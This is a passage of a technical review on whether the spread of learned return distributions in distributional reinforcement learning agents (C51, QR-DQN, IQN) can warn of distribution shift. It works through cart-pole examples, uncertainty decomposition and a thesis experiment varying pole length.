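# Return-distribution uncertainty as a signal of distribution shift in deployed reinforcement learning agents

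## What is a return distribution, and when has an agent left its training distribution?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Training normally takes place in a simulator or on recorded experience, and engineers then deploy the agent elsewhere, often with its neural network frozen. If the new conditions differ from the old ones, the agent goes on choosing actions as before, and the standard algorithms give no warning that its experience no longer applies. Researchers have therefore looked for a quantity that rises when conditions change and that a person or a safety system could monitor. Some agents predict a probability distribution of future reward for each action, and the width of that distribution might grow in conditions the agent has never met. Another, related candidate is the disagreement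 among several separately trained predictions of average future reward.

### A cart, a pole and a return

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A policy is the agent's rule for acting, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

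The running example is a small control problem described in *Cart Pole*, a page in the documentation of the Gymnasium software library. A hinge joins a pole to a cart on a frictionless track, and at each step the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns one point. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. Each of the four state variables starts at a random value between −0.05 and 0.05, and after that the physics involves no chance.

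The return is the discounted sum of rewards from a given moment on:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a full 500-step episode has a return of 99.3, and an episode in which the pole falls after 20 steps has a return of 18.2. A point earned 100 steps from now adds only 0.37 to the current return.

The Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the average return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets it equal to the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected Q-value of the next state and action. Most agents in this literature derive from the deep Q-network (DQN), which trains a neural network to satisfy this equation.

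A Q-value is an average, so it can hide large differences between returns. Suppose gusts of wind now hit the cart, and from a difficult tilt, a push to the left keeps the pole up nine times in ten, but otherwise the pole falls after 20 steps. The Q-value of that push is 91.2, even though no episode produces that return.

### Learning the whole distribution

Let Z(s, a) stand for the random return itself, of which Q(s, a) is the mean. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, made this random quantity the thing to learn. It satisfies a Bellman equation of its own:

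Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Z(S′, A′)

Here the equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. Randomness enters in three places: the reward R, the next state and action (S′, A′), and the return that follows from them. When the reward and the next state and action are certain, the return distribution at one state is the distribution at the next, scaled by γ and shifted by the reward. Its standard deviation is then γ = 0.99 times that of its successor, and it shrinks toward zero over a long chain of such steps. So when the environment and the policy are both deterministic, the true return distribution is a single point, which matters a great deal for the cart and pole.

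C51, the algorithm that Bellemare and his co-authors built on the equation, fixes 51 possible returns and trains the network to give a probability to each. In their experiments on Atari video games, these bins ran from −10 to 10, but the range would have to reach about 100 for the cart and pole. An update takes the predicted distribution at the next state, multiplies every bin value by γ and adds the reward. The resulting values almost never fall on the original grid, so the algorithm splits each one's probability between the two neighbouring bins, giving more to the closer bin. With bins 0.4 apart, a value of 0.5 gives three quarters of its probability to the bin at 0.4 and one quarter to the bin at 0.8. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards this target. The split preserves the mean, but it can turn a single certain return into two possible returns.

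*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, by Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, introduced QR-DQN. This algorithm instead fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, so the designer doesn't have to guess the range of returns beforehand. For each action, the network outputs N numbers, each with probability 1/N. The i-th number estimates the quantile at level (2i − 1)/(2N), where the quantile at level τ is the value that the return stays below with probability τ. With N = 4, the levels are 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The Atari agents used N = 200.

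The quantile regression loss does the training. For a predicted quantile θ at level τ and a target return z, it is

loss = (z − θ) × (τ − 1{z < θ})

where 1{z < θ} equals 1 if the prediction is above the target and 0 if it is not. A prediction one unit too low costs τ, and a prediction one unit too high costs 1 − τ. At τ = 0.9 an underestimate therefore costs nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, and training pushes the prediction up until nine tenths of the targets lie below it. The targets come from the Bellman equation: the reward, plus γ times each of the N quantiles for the best action at the next state. QR-DQN applies the loss to every pair of predicted quantile and target, usually with the kink at zero smoothed out.

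QR-DQN uses fixed quantile levels. *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) made the level an input instead. Its network, IQN, takes a state and a level τ drawn at random between 0 and 1, and outputs the return at that level for each action. Each update draws one set of levels for the predictions and an independent set for the targets, then applies the same loss as QR-DQN to every pair. After training, a user can query the network at any number of levels, and its precision depends on the size of the network and the amount of training. Most of the work on return spread as a warning uses one of these two quantile networks.

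C51 and QR-DQN were designed to improve play, not to detect unfamiliar conditions. Across 57 Atari games, their median scores were 178% and 211% of a human baseline, compared with 79% for DQN. These scores don't measure how accurately the networks reproduce the width of a return distribution, as opposed to its mean.

The evidence on whether learned return distributions match actual returns is mixed. The QR-DQN paper tests this directly in a small two-room maze, where wind pushes the agent and one move in ten goes in a random direction. The researchers ran a fixed policy 1,000 times to record the returns from the starting square, then trained 32 quantiles over 10,000 episodes. The learned distribution approached the recorded one. But every episode began on that square, so it was about the most familiar state in the maze.

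Some of the width of a predicted return distribution can come from the algorithm. The Atari emulator is deterministic, yet Bellemare and colleagues found that C51's distributions often looked close to Gaussian instead of concentrating on one or two values. They attributed this to how the algorithm discretises the effect of discounting. The IQN paper also notes that C51 preserves the mean but overestimates the variance.

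Some of the spread in returns also comes from what the agent cannot see. In Pong, the exact timing of a reward depends on internal registers that never appear on the screen, so C51 predicted a return distribution with two peaks. In the cart-and-pole task, the agent cannot see how much time has passed. If the pole is perfectly balanced, the return still to come is about 99 ten steps into an episode but 9.6 ten steps before the cut-off, even though the agent observes the same four numbers both times. This difference disappears if the training code treats the cut-off as an interruption rather than a real ending.

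For a fixed policy, repeated application of the distributional Bellman equation converges to the true return distribution. Bellemare and colleagues proved that when an agent is still improving its policy, only the mean is guaranteed to converge. For example, suppose a state leads to a choice between a certain 0 and a coin flip between +1 and −1. Both options average 0, so the preferred action can alternate from one update to the next. The predicted distribution then alternates between a single point at 0 and an even split between +1 and −1, while its mean stays at 0.

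### Two measures of width

Return spread means the width of one learned return distribution, and researchers measure it in two ways. Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021), in *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, a study of simulated driving, took the variance of the predicted returns over evenly spaced quantile levels. Stan (2025), in *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology that uses the cart and pole, took the interquartile range:

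IQR = Q₀.₇₅ − Q₀.₂₅

This is the distance between the 75th and 25th percentiles, so it covers the middle half of the distribution and ignores the tails.

The choice between variance and interquartile range can determine whether a detector responds at all. In the windy example, where the push to the left works nine times in ten, both percentiles are 99.3, so the interquartile range is zero, while the variance is about 590 and the standard deviation 24. A rare disaster does not affect the interquartile range until its probability reaches a quarter. On the other hand, a single badly fitted extreme quantile can inflate the variance without changing the interquartile range. Both measures also depend on the units of reward. If a designer awards ten points per step instead of one, the interquartile range grows tenfold and the variance a hundredfold, though the task is the same, so a threshold from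 one problem is of little use in another.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A wide distribution can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the environment, and more data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge, and more relevant data would reduce it. Hoel and his co-authors illustrate both with examples from driving. When a car approaches an intersection where a building blocks the view, another vehicle may or may not emerge. The agent cannot know which will happen, however many such intersections it has crossed, so its uncertainty is aleatoric. If the agent trained only among normal drivers and now meets one who is speeding, its uncertainty about what to do is epistemic, because training among speeding drivers would have reduced it.

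By definition, the return distribution describes aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the return itself. The C51, QR-DQN and IQN papers all say this and distinguish that randomness from uncertainty about the estimate. A network trained on very little data can be badly wrong about a return that has no randomness.

To estimate epistemic uncertainty, researchers commonly train an ensemble, meaning several networks or several output heads on the same task, and measure value disagreement, the variance among their Q-values. Return spread measures how far apart the quantiles are within one prediction, while value disagreement measures how much the predicted average returns differ across the ensemble. If ten networks all predict the same wide range of returns at the blocked intersection, return spread is high and value disagreement is low. The reverse holds if each network predicts a narrow range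 centered on a different return. Below, "value uncertainty" refers to both signals together.

In practice, the separation is imperfect. *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Clements, Van Delft and colleagues, 2020) points out that the variance of learned quantiles measures aleatoric uncertainty reasonably well on familiar data, but that on unfamiliar data it also reflects errors in the quantiles. The paper treats this as a defect and derives formulas to separate the two components, but this sensitivity to unfamiliar data is what makes the variance attractive as a warning signal.

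### What can shift

An out-of-distribution (OOD) state, transition or environment is one that the training distribution did not cover. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) observe in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that researchers have not agreed on what the term means for a reinforcement learning agent. Earlier studies used it for random environments, corrupted observations, unfamiliar states and altered physics.

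*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) breaks one step of interaction into the parts that generate it. An episode starts in some state, the agent receives an observation of the state, its policy produces an action, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward follows. Each part has its own probability distribution, and a shift requires at least one of these distributions to change. The examples in the table apply this scheme to the cart and pole.

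| Component | Distribution that changes | Cart-and-pole example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | starting state s₀ | Episodes begin with the pole leaning 10 degrees |
| Observations | observation o, given state s | The angle sensor reports left as right |
| Policy implementation | action a, given s and o, with the same learned parameters | Engineers store the network at lower numerical precision, and some pushes change direction |
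| Dynamics | next state s′, given s and a | The pole is twice as long |
| Rewards | reward r, given s, a and s′ | Only steps near the centre of the track earn a point |

Any of these changes can happen between training and deployment, partway through deployment, or both. The timing matters for a detector because, when a change happens during deployment, the detector can compare data from before and after it.

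Wibowo and colleagues distinguish distribution shift from ordinary changes in what an agent observes. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the observations change but there is no shift. There is a shift if a new rule makes the obstacles move two cells per step. An agent that visits new states only because learning has changed its policy does not count as a shift either. They also give an example of a shift that cannot be detected from the observations alone. A robot begins 70% of its episodes on the left, and its camera reports the side correctly. Later, only 30% of episodes begin on the left, but the camera now swaps left and right. The robot sees "left" 70% of the time in both periods, so the change becomes detectable only when the robot moves and the picture moves the wrong way.

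For value uncertainty a coarser division is also needed, and it follows one that Prashant and colleagues draw. In an unfamiliar-state shift, the agent reaches states that it seldom or never saw in training. In a changed-environment shift, the dynamics, observations or rewards differ from training, even if the individual states look familiar. The strict taxonomy would leave out some unfamiliar states, for instance those that a policy wanders into while every generating rule stays put. They belong here all the same, because an agent in such a state has as little experience to draw on as one whose environment has changed. (Prashant and colleagues go further and class highly random states as OOD even if the agent knows them well. That usage would make aleatoric uncertainty a shift by definition, and it would settle in advance the very thing that needs testing.)

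A pole that starts at 10 degrees on an ordinary cart puts the agent in an unfamiliar state under unchanged physics. When a longer pole stands upright, the agent has seen the four numbers it observes thousands of times, and only the consequences of a push are new. This matters for detection because a frozen quantile network computes its distribution from the current observation and the action, so the same observation and action produce the same spread whatever the length of the pole. The longer pole can affect the spread only later, by carrying the system to combinations of angle and speed that the old pole seldom reached. A changed reward might not affect the spread at all.

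### Scoring a warning signal

Most experiments in this field evaluate a detector on cases that the researcher has labelled familiar or OOD. The most common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. For example, return spread might be 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 at four familiar moments and 0.5 and 1.2 at two moments after a shift. The shifted moment has the higher spread in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. A value well below 0.5 means that the signal falls when conditions change, so a warning system that treats high values as a sign of shift would do worse than chance.

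Unlike AUROC, a working alarm requires a threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of familiar cases in which the alarm sounds. With a threshold of 0.4 in the example above, one familiar moment in four sets off the alarm. A rate that looks small can be intolerable when the detector checks every step. At 1% per step, an uneventful episode of 500 steps produces five false alarms on average.

Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a shift and the alarm. AUROC does not measure it. If the pole falls 20 steps after the change, an alarm with a delay of 30 steps is useless, however cleanly the scores separate over a whole episode. Raising the threshold generally reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay.

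### The hypothesis

Stan gives the simplest argument for using return spread as a warning. In a deterministic task such as cart-pole, the agent learns to expect consistent returns, so its quantiles move closer together. If the dynamics then change, the agent encounters unfamiliar states and outcomes, and the quantiles should spread apart. A deterministic task suits this test because randomness in the physics cannot cause any widening, although hidden variables and the algorithm's own errors still can.

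The hypothesis under test is that a trained agent predicts narrow return distributions where it has experience and wide ones where it has none. Theory supports the first part for deterministic environments, where the true return distribution is a single point and a well-trained quantile network should come close to it given plenty of experience. The second part is an empirical claim about how neural networks behave outside their training data. It does not follow from the definition of a return distribution or from the loss, which constrains the network only on the data it trains on.

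## Why might predicted returns spread out in unfamiliar conditions?

The case for treating return spread as a warning draws on an older statistical argument about epistemic uncertainty. Data constrain a model best where they are plentiful, so uncertainty about the right prediction should rise where they are sparse. Algebraically, whether the width of one learned return distribution includes that uncertainty depends on whether the errors in different quantiles are correlated.

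### Uncertainty and data density

Williams, Qazaz and colleagues (1995) worked out the argument for regression in *On the Relationship between Bayesian Error Bars and the Input Data Density*. They split the variance of a prediction into noise in the data and uncertainty about the model's weights, and studied how the weight uncertainty depends on where the training inputs lie. Their simplest model divides the input range into bins and estimates one average per bin. Suppose the bins are ranges of pole angle, the noise variance is 4, and the variance of each estimate before training is 100. After training, that variance is still 100 in an empty bin, but 3.8 in a bin with one data point and 0.04 in a bin with a hundred. For smoother models, weight uncertainty was roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training inputs, and a small neural network showed the same pattern.

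In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) build a detector on the premise that training reduces epistemic uncertainty about the Q-values of state-action pairs the agent experiences and leaves it high for all others. High uncertainty should therefore mark a pair as out-of-distribution. They estimate this uncertainty from several sampled Q-value predictions, for instance from an ensemble, and note that distributional reinforcement learning has a different goal.

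However, the density argument does not cover the region that matters for detection, which is far from the data. Williams and colleagues note that the inverse relation between uncertainty and data density holds at best where data are dense, and there the noise term is much larger than the weight term anyway. Far from the data, uncertainty returns to its level before training. A detector therefore relies on that level being high everywhere outside the data.

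*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) shows that epistemic uncertainty need not be high in unfamiliar conditions. Its example is a model class with only two hypotheses, which disagree at every input. For the cart and pole, one hypothesis might be that the return is 99 from every state, and the other that it is 50 from every state. A single episode rules out one of them. Correct Bayesian reasoning then leaves no epistemic uncertainty, even at pole angles the agent has never met, so the agent gets no warning that those angles are unfamiliar.

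D'Angelo and Henning found a similar problem in neural networks, even though these can represent far more than two functions. In infinitely wide networks, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible, several common architectures gave uncertainties that did not follow the density of the data. Finite networks gave consistent results. By contrast, in a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel, data at one input has almost no influence on predictions at distant inputs, so uncertainty stays high far from the data. Whether uncertainty rises in unfamiliar conditions therefore depends on the prior implied by the architecture and initial weights, as well as on the lack of data. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise point out that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give meaningful uncertainty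 at extreme inputs.

### What the quantile loss leaves open

Even where epistemic uncertainty rises, the quantile loss does not train a network to predict a wider return distribution. If anything, scarce data make the fitted distribution too narrow. Suppose an agent has observed exactly one return, 40, from some state. The loss at that state is smallest when every quantile equals 40, so a perfect fit has zero width. With n independent returns from a distribution of variance σ², the fitted distribution has an average variance of σ²(n − 1)/n, which is half the true variance for n = 2 and 99% of it for n = 100. The same conclusion holds with bootstrapping, where the targets are themselves predictions for the next state. After one observed transition, the target has γ times the width predicted at that successor and includes none of the randomness in which successor follows.

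A real network also shares its weights across states, so the width of its predicted return distribution at a rarely visited state comes largely from similar states that the agent visited more often. At a state unlike any in training, the width depends on the initial weights and how training on other states changed them. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) describe the same problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, for networks that predict the next state as a Gaussian with a learned variance. They write that the variance takes arbitrary values for out-of-distribution inputs, and that in practice it sometimes collapsed to zero or exploded. Their networks predict states rather than returns and use a different loss, but the same reasoning applies to return quantiles, because no training target constrains their width at unfamiliar states.

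Quantile bounds do not reliably widen by themselves on unfamiliar inputs, so engineers who use quantile networks outside reinforcement learning often add a separate estimate of epistemic uncertainty. *Single-Model Uncertainties for Deep Learning* (2018) pairs quantile regression with extra linear outputs that are trained to be zero on familiar data, so a non-zero output suggests an unfamiliar input. *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* (2020), a method for robot control, uses such outputs to widen its quantile bounds where it has no data.

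### Splitting the variance

To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, Clements and colleagues start from the fact that many networks fit the same data about equally well. They define a probability distribution over the network's parameters θ, called the posterior, which gives more weight to parameters that fit the data better. Let yᵢ(θ) be the i-th of N quantiles that the network with parameters θ predicts for some state and action. They then define:

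epistemic variance = average over i of Var_θ[yᵢ(θ)]

aleatoric variance = Var over i of E_θ[yᵢ(θ)]

Here Var_θ and E_θ are the variance and mean over plausible networks. The epistemic part is the variance across networks in the prediction for each quantile, averaged over all the quantiles. The aleatoric part is the spread between quantiles after each one is averaged across networks.

The two parts add up to the total variance of all quantiles from all networks. To prove it, let mᵢ be the average of the i-th quantile over networks, and m the average of everything. Each prediction's distance from m has two pieces:

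yᵢ(θ) − m = (yᵢ(θ) − mᵢ) + (mᵢ − m)

Squaring this and averaging over networks and quantiles turns the first bracket into the epistemic variance and the second into the aleatoric variance. The cross term vanishes because, for any one quantile, the second bracket is the same for every network and the first averages to zero over networks. With unlimited data, all plausible networks predict the same quantiles, so only the aleatoric variance remains.

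The same total also divides in another way, which bears directly on the two warning signals. Taking the variance within each network first gives

total variance = average return spread + value disagreement

Return spread here means the variance, not the interquartile range. Comparing the two divisions shows that epistemic uncertainty adds to the networks' average spread when they disagree about the shape of the return distribution. When they disagree only about the level of the whole distribution, the disagreement appears in their means but not in any network's spread. Clements and colleagues prove that, on average, one network's spread overestimates the aleatoric variance unless the networks agree on the shape.

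This excess is the best theoretical reason to expect return spread to work as a warning. Suppose that at an unfamiliar state every quantile has an error of variance v, and any two errors have correlation ρ. The expected rise in return spread is then

v(1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N

If a network predicts 200 quantiles with independent errors, each with variance v, the spread rises by 0.995v, so the network acts almost like an ensemble of 200. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the spread rises by about 0.1v, and the other 0.9v appears as value disagreement. If all the quantiles are wrong by the same amount, the spread does not change.

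Clements and colleagues provide a little evidence on how correlated the errors are. They compared one network with twenty outputs to an ensemble of twenty networks on a toy regression problem. With ten neurons per hidden layer, the single network's outputs were strongly correlated and gave poor uncertainty estimates, but with a hundred, its estimates came close to the ensemble's. This is encouraging for large networks, but the method deliberately sampled varied parameters, which ordinary QR-DQN training does not do. In a deterministic task, all the quantiles also have nearly the same targets and share the same hidden layers, so their errors seem likely to move together. IQN ties neighbouring quantiles still more closely because the quantile level is an input to one shared function.

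An experiment in a small grid world with a cliff also provides indirect evidence. A route along the ledge averages 4.8 points but carries a 5% risk that a gust of wind will blow the agent off, while a safe route always earns 4. One cautious agent measured risk by the spread of a single network's quantiles. Clements and colleagues report that this agent overestimated the risk, took longer to find the safe route and fell more often than an agent with an unbiased estimate. Return spread apparently contained some epistemic uncertainty during learning. But the agent was still gathering data about those states, so the experiment does not show what happens when a trained agent leaves its training conditions.

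### Two networks and four quantiles

Averaging over all plausible networks is impractical, so Clements and colleagues use just two, A and B, sampled approximately from the posterior:

epistemic estimate = ½ × average over i of (yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B))²

aleatoric estimate = covariance over i of yᵢ(A) and yᵢ(B)

The squared difference between two independent draws is halved because it is, on average, twice their variance. In the covariance, errors that are independent in A and B cancel on average, leaving only the pattern that both networks learned from the data. Both estimators are unbiased if the two networks are independent draws from the posterior.

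In a familiar but risky state, both networks might predict the quantiles (0, 4, 16, 20). The mean is 10, so the deviations are −10, −6, 6 and 10. The aleatoric estimate is the average of their squares, which is 68. The epistemic estimate is zero because the networks agree exactly.

In an unfamiliar state, A might predict (9, 10, 10, 11) and B might predict (19, 20, 20, 21). Both distributions have the same narrow shape, so the covariance is only 0.5. But every quantile differs by 10, so half the squared difference is 50. The table adds a third state, also unfamiliar, where the networks agree on the mean but not on the shape.

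| State | Network A | Network B | Return spread of A | Return spread of B | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, risky | 0, 4, 16, 20 | 0, 4, 16, 20 | 68 | 68 | 68 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar, levels differ | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 19, 20, 20, 21 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Unfamiliar, shapes differ | 9, 10, 10, 11 | 0, 4, 16, 20 | 0.5 | 68 | 5 | 29.25 |

An alarm that triggers when return spread exceeds 10 would trigger in the familiar state but not in the unfamiliar state where the levels differ. The interquartile range has the same problem, since interpolating between QR-DQN's quantile levels gives 16 for the familiar state and 1 for the unfamiliar one. Because the familiar state has the larger spread, no threshold can flag the unfamiliar state without also flagging the familiar one.

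In the state where the shapes differ, the alarm depends on which network the engineers happened to deploy. It fires with B and stays silent with A. Value disagreement would miss this state altogether, since both means are 10, whereas the epistemic estimate compares the networks quantile by quantile and finds a difference. (The figure of 50 for the other unfamiliar state is a sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of networks. Dividing by the number of networks would give 25.)

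The numbers above are invented and show only what can happen. On a toy dataset with 50 quantiles, Clements and colleagues found that the epistemic estimate was small near the data and large far away, while the aleatoric estimate tracked the noise. The epistemic estimate can still fail if both networks make the same mistake. For example, if both overestimate every quantile by a similar amount, they differ little and the estimate is small.

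### Outputs beyond the data

Research on how networks extrapolate gives some idea of how the width of the predicted return distribution behaves at inputs outside the training range. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones, so the function the network computes consists of flat pieces joined at creases. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that outside the training range, such a network's predictions quickly become linear along any direction from the origin. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) attributes this to the outermost pieces, which extend indefinitely because there is no data out there to create further creases.

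If two quantiles each change linearly, so does the gap between them. Suppose that at the largest tilt seen in training, a cart-and-pole agent predicts a 75th-percentile return of 95 and a 25th-percentile return of 90. Beyond that tilt, the upper prediction might fall by 1 per degree and the lower by 3, so the interquartile range would grow from 5 to 15 over five degrees. If the slopes are swapped, the gap closes after 2.5 degrees, and the 75th percentile then falls below the 25th. A network with either pair of slopes could fit the training data equally well.

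*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move away from the training data. This constant is often close to the best prediction the network could make without using the input. For the quantile loss, the best constant at each level is the corresponding quantile of all training targets pooled. The predicted returns of a quantile network that behaved this way would therefore drift towards the spread of returns across its whole training experience.

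That would be useful in a task where returns differ greatly between states but are predictable within each one, because the pooled distribution is wide and predictions for familiar states are narrow. It would be less useful for a well-trained cart-and-pole agent, because nearly all of its recent returns are close to the maximum, so the pooled distribution is narrow too. The drift could widen or narrow the prediction, depending on what the agent experienced in training.

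### Different inputs, the same features

Predicted returns can also fail to spread out because the network does not distinguish an unfamiliar observation from a familiar one. Its last hidden layer turns each observation into a list of numbers, called features, and the output layer computes the quantiles from those features alone. Two observations with the same features therefore have the same quantiles and the same width. The formula that Williams and colleagues derive for weight uncertainty also depends on the input only through its features.

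For example, if the cart seldom strays from the centre during training, the network may learn to give its position almost no weight. When the cart is 2.3 units from the centre, just inside the limit of 2.4, the features are almost the same as at the centre, so the predicted returns stay high and tightly clustered. An ensemble whose output heads share their hidden layers has the same weakness, because every head receives the same features. Fully separate networks may learn different features, but they can also all learn to ignore the same variable.

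Good generalization can require this insensitivity. A driving agent should ignore the colour of other cars, but if it does, its uncertainty won't rise when it sees a new colour. D'Angelo and Henning argue that there is a trade-off, because building in knowledge that improves generalization can reduce uncertainty on OOD inputs. Low uncertainty is harmless if the agent still acts well. In the cart-pole task, however, position matters, so an agent that is insensitive to it can be in danger while its uncertainty stays low.

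### Distributions that collapse during training

The width can be wrong even on familiar data. Most quantile agents train with a smoothed loss called the quantile Huber loss. As Dabney and colleagues define it, this loss penalizes the squared error when the prediction is within κ of the target, with different weights for overestimates and underestimates. Outside that range, it reverts to the ordinary quantile loss. The smoothing makes training more stable, but an asymmetric squared loss produces expectiles instead of quantiles. Expectiles relate to the mean as quantiles relate to the median, and they generally lie closer together than quantiles do.

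For example, if the return is a coin flip between +1 and −1, the correct quartiles are −1 and +1, and the interquartile range is 2. If the squared part of the loss covers every error, the output at level τ settles at 2τ − 1, so the outputs at levels 0.25 and 0.75 are −0.5 and 0.5, and the apparent interquartile range is 1. At the state one step earlier, training treats these outputs as if they were samples of the return. With no intermediate reward or discount, the range there is about 0.54, and it keeps shrinking at earlier states. *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that naive expectile learning of this kind quickly converges to a single point.

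*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Dual Expectile-Quantile Regression* (2023) notes that the Huber loss is often more efficient in practice but lacks the guarantees on estimating the return distribution. The paper's method instead learns expectiles and quantiles together.

Replacing the Huber loss does not remove every source of distortion. In *Quantile Geometry Regularization for Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that, more generally, a finite set of quantiles does not hold enough information for an exact Bellman update. If a state leads to one of two successors, for instance, the medians of the successors' returns do not determine the median of its own return. Errors can therefore build up from state to state. The Huber loss makes this worse, they argue, and the learned distribution may collapse towards its mean. The paper illustrates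 this with a chain of four states, where the only reward comes at the end and is drawn from a distribution with peaks around −2 and +2. IQN's estimate of the return from the first state lost much of the variance.

Zhang and colleagues counter the shrinkage by adding a correction to each training target. In one version it equals ε(2τ − 1), which raises the upper quantiles, lowers the lower ones and leaves the mean unchanged. The target's interquartile range grows by ε, whether or not the state is familiar. The correction may represent risk better, but part of the width then comes from a setting the designer chose.

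Quantile collapse could suppress false alarms in risky familiar states, since their predicted return distributions would be narrow too. But the alarm also needs the quantiles to separate in unfamiliar states, and a network that has learned nearly the same output for every quantile is unlikely to separate them there.

### Targets built from predictions

Clements and colleagues note that when training uses Bellman targets instead of complete observed returns, their estimates capture only "one-step" epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the target, not about the return itself. Suppose a move earns 1 point and leads to a state whose true value is 10, but the network that supplies the targets values that state at 50. This can easily happen because the target uses the action that looks best at the next state, which the agent may never have tried there. With γ = 0.99, the target is 50.5,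 while the move's true value is 10.9. If A and B both train on this target many times, they will agree almost perfectly on a value of about 50.5. Return spread has the same flaw, since the spread learned for the earlier state comes from the spread the target network predicts for the next one.

A better estimate has to carry uncertainty backwards from later states. *Some Supervision Required* (2022) does so with a discounted sum of one-step uncertainties along the agent's path. Networks trained to predict that sum directly were very unstable, so the method predicts its square root instead. The uncertainty Bellman equation handles variances in a similar way:

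u(s, a) = local uncertainty at (s, a) + γ² × average u at the next state and action

The discount is squared because multiplying a random quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². With γ = 0.99, if the local uncertainty is zero and the next state's is 100, the equation gives about 98, while a one-step estimate gives zero. *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that the solution is a guaranteed upper bound on the variance of the value, so it can exceed the true uncertainty. The guarantee also requires sound local uncertainties, which a network can't provide if it can't tell new states from old ones.

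## Does the width of one return distribution rise when the environment changes?

Return spread rose after large environment changes in the only experiment that tests this directly, but it did not grow steadily with the size of the change. The experiment, from Stan's bachelor's thesis of June 2025, covers one trained agent on one simple task. The designers of a few robots also use the width of a single return distribution to judge ordinary risk while the robot moves, but they have not measured how well it detects a shift.

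### Nine pole lengths

Stan trained a QR-DQN agent on the cart-pole task, with the pole length set to 0.5, until its performance converged. The discount factor was 0.99. The network had two hidden layers of 256 units and ten quantile outputs per action, at levels from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The interquartile range is the difference between the eighth output (level 0.75) and the third (level 0.25).

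The agent then ran for 100 episodes at each of nine lengths, without further training. At every step, the code computed the interquartile range of the return distribution for the chosen action. Stan averaged this range over the second half of each episode, where the agent usually strays furthest from familiar behaviour, and then over the 100 episodes. If the result exceeded the value at length 0.5 by more than 0.01, the rule labelled the environment as different.

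| Pole length | Mean spread | Difference from 0.5 | Label | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | +0.414 | different | full 500 steps |
| 0.45 | 0.185 | +0.0002 | same | full 500 steps |
| 0.5 (training) | 0.185 | – | – | full 500 steps |
| 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.0000 | same | full 500 steps |
| 1.0 | 2.18 | +1.99 | different | not stated |
| 2.0 | 2.64 | +2.45 | different | early failures |
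| 3.0 | 2.19 | +2.01 | different | early failures |
| 10 | 1.45 | +1.26 | different | early failures |
| 20 | 1.03 | +0.85 | different | early failures |

Doubling the length of the pole multiplies the spread by about twelve, but the spread stays small compared with the return. An agent that never lets the pole fall gets a return of 100 at this discount factor, so the spread grows from about 0.2% of that return to 2.6% at most.

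### Spread and the size of the shift

Stan concludes that the spread increases as the pole length moves further from the training length. For longer poles, this holds only up to a length of 2.0. Beyond that the spread falls, and at length 20, forty times the training length, it is less than half its value at length 1.0. The spread may show that something has changed, but it does not measure how much, because poles twice and six times the original length both produce a spread of about 2.2.

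One possible reason for the decline is that long poles fall slowly. The pole's length affects the spread only through the states that the system reaches. From the same small lean, a pole of length 20 takes about six times as long to fall as the training pole, so the agent may spend more of each episode near the upright position, where it learned to predict narrow distributions.

Another possible reason is that the spread tracks expected failure. Every step earns one point, so uncertainty about the return comes from uncertainty about when the episode will end. An episode that ends after n steps has a return of 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ). If the agent predicts quartiles of 8 and 12 remaining steps, the corresponding returns are 7.7 and 11.4, and the interquartile range is 3.6. If the quartiles are 3 and 4 steps, the range is only 1.0, because little return remains to vary. The spread would then be narrow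 when the pole is safe, wide when a fall is likely but its timing is unclear, and narrow again just before the fall.

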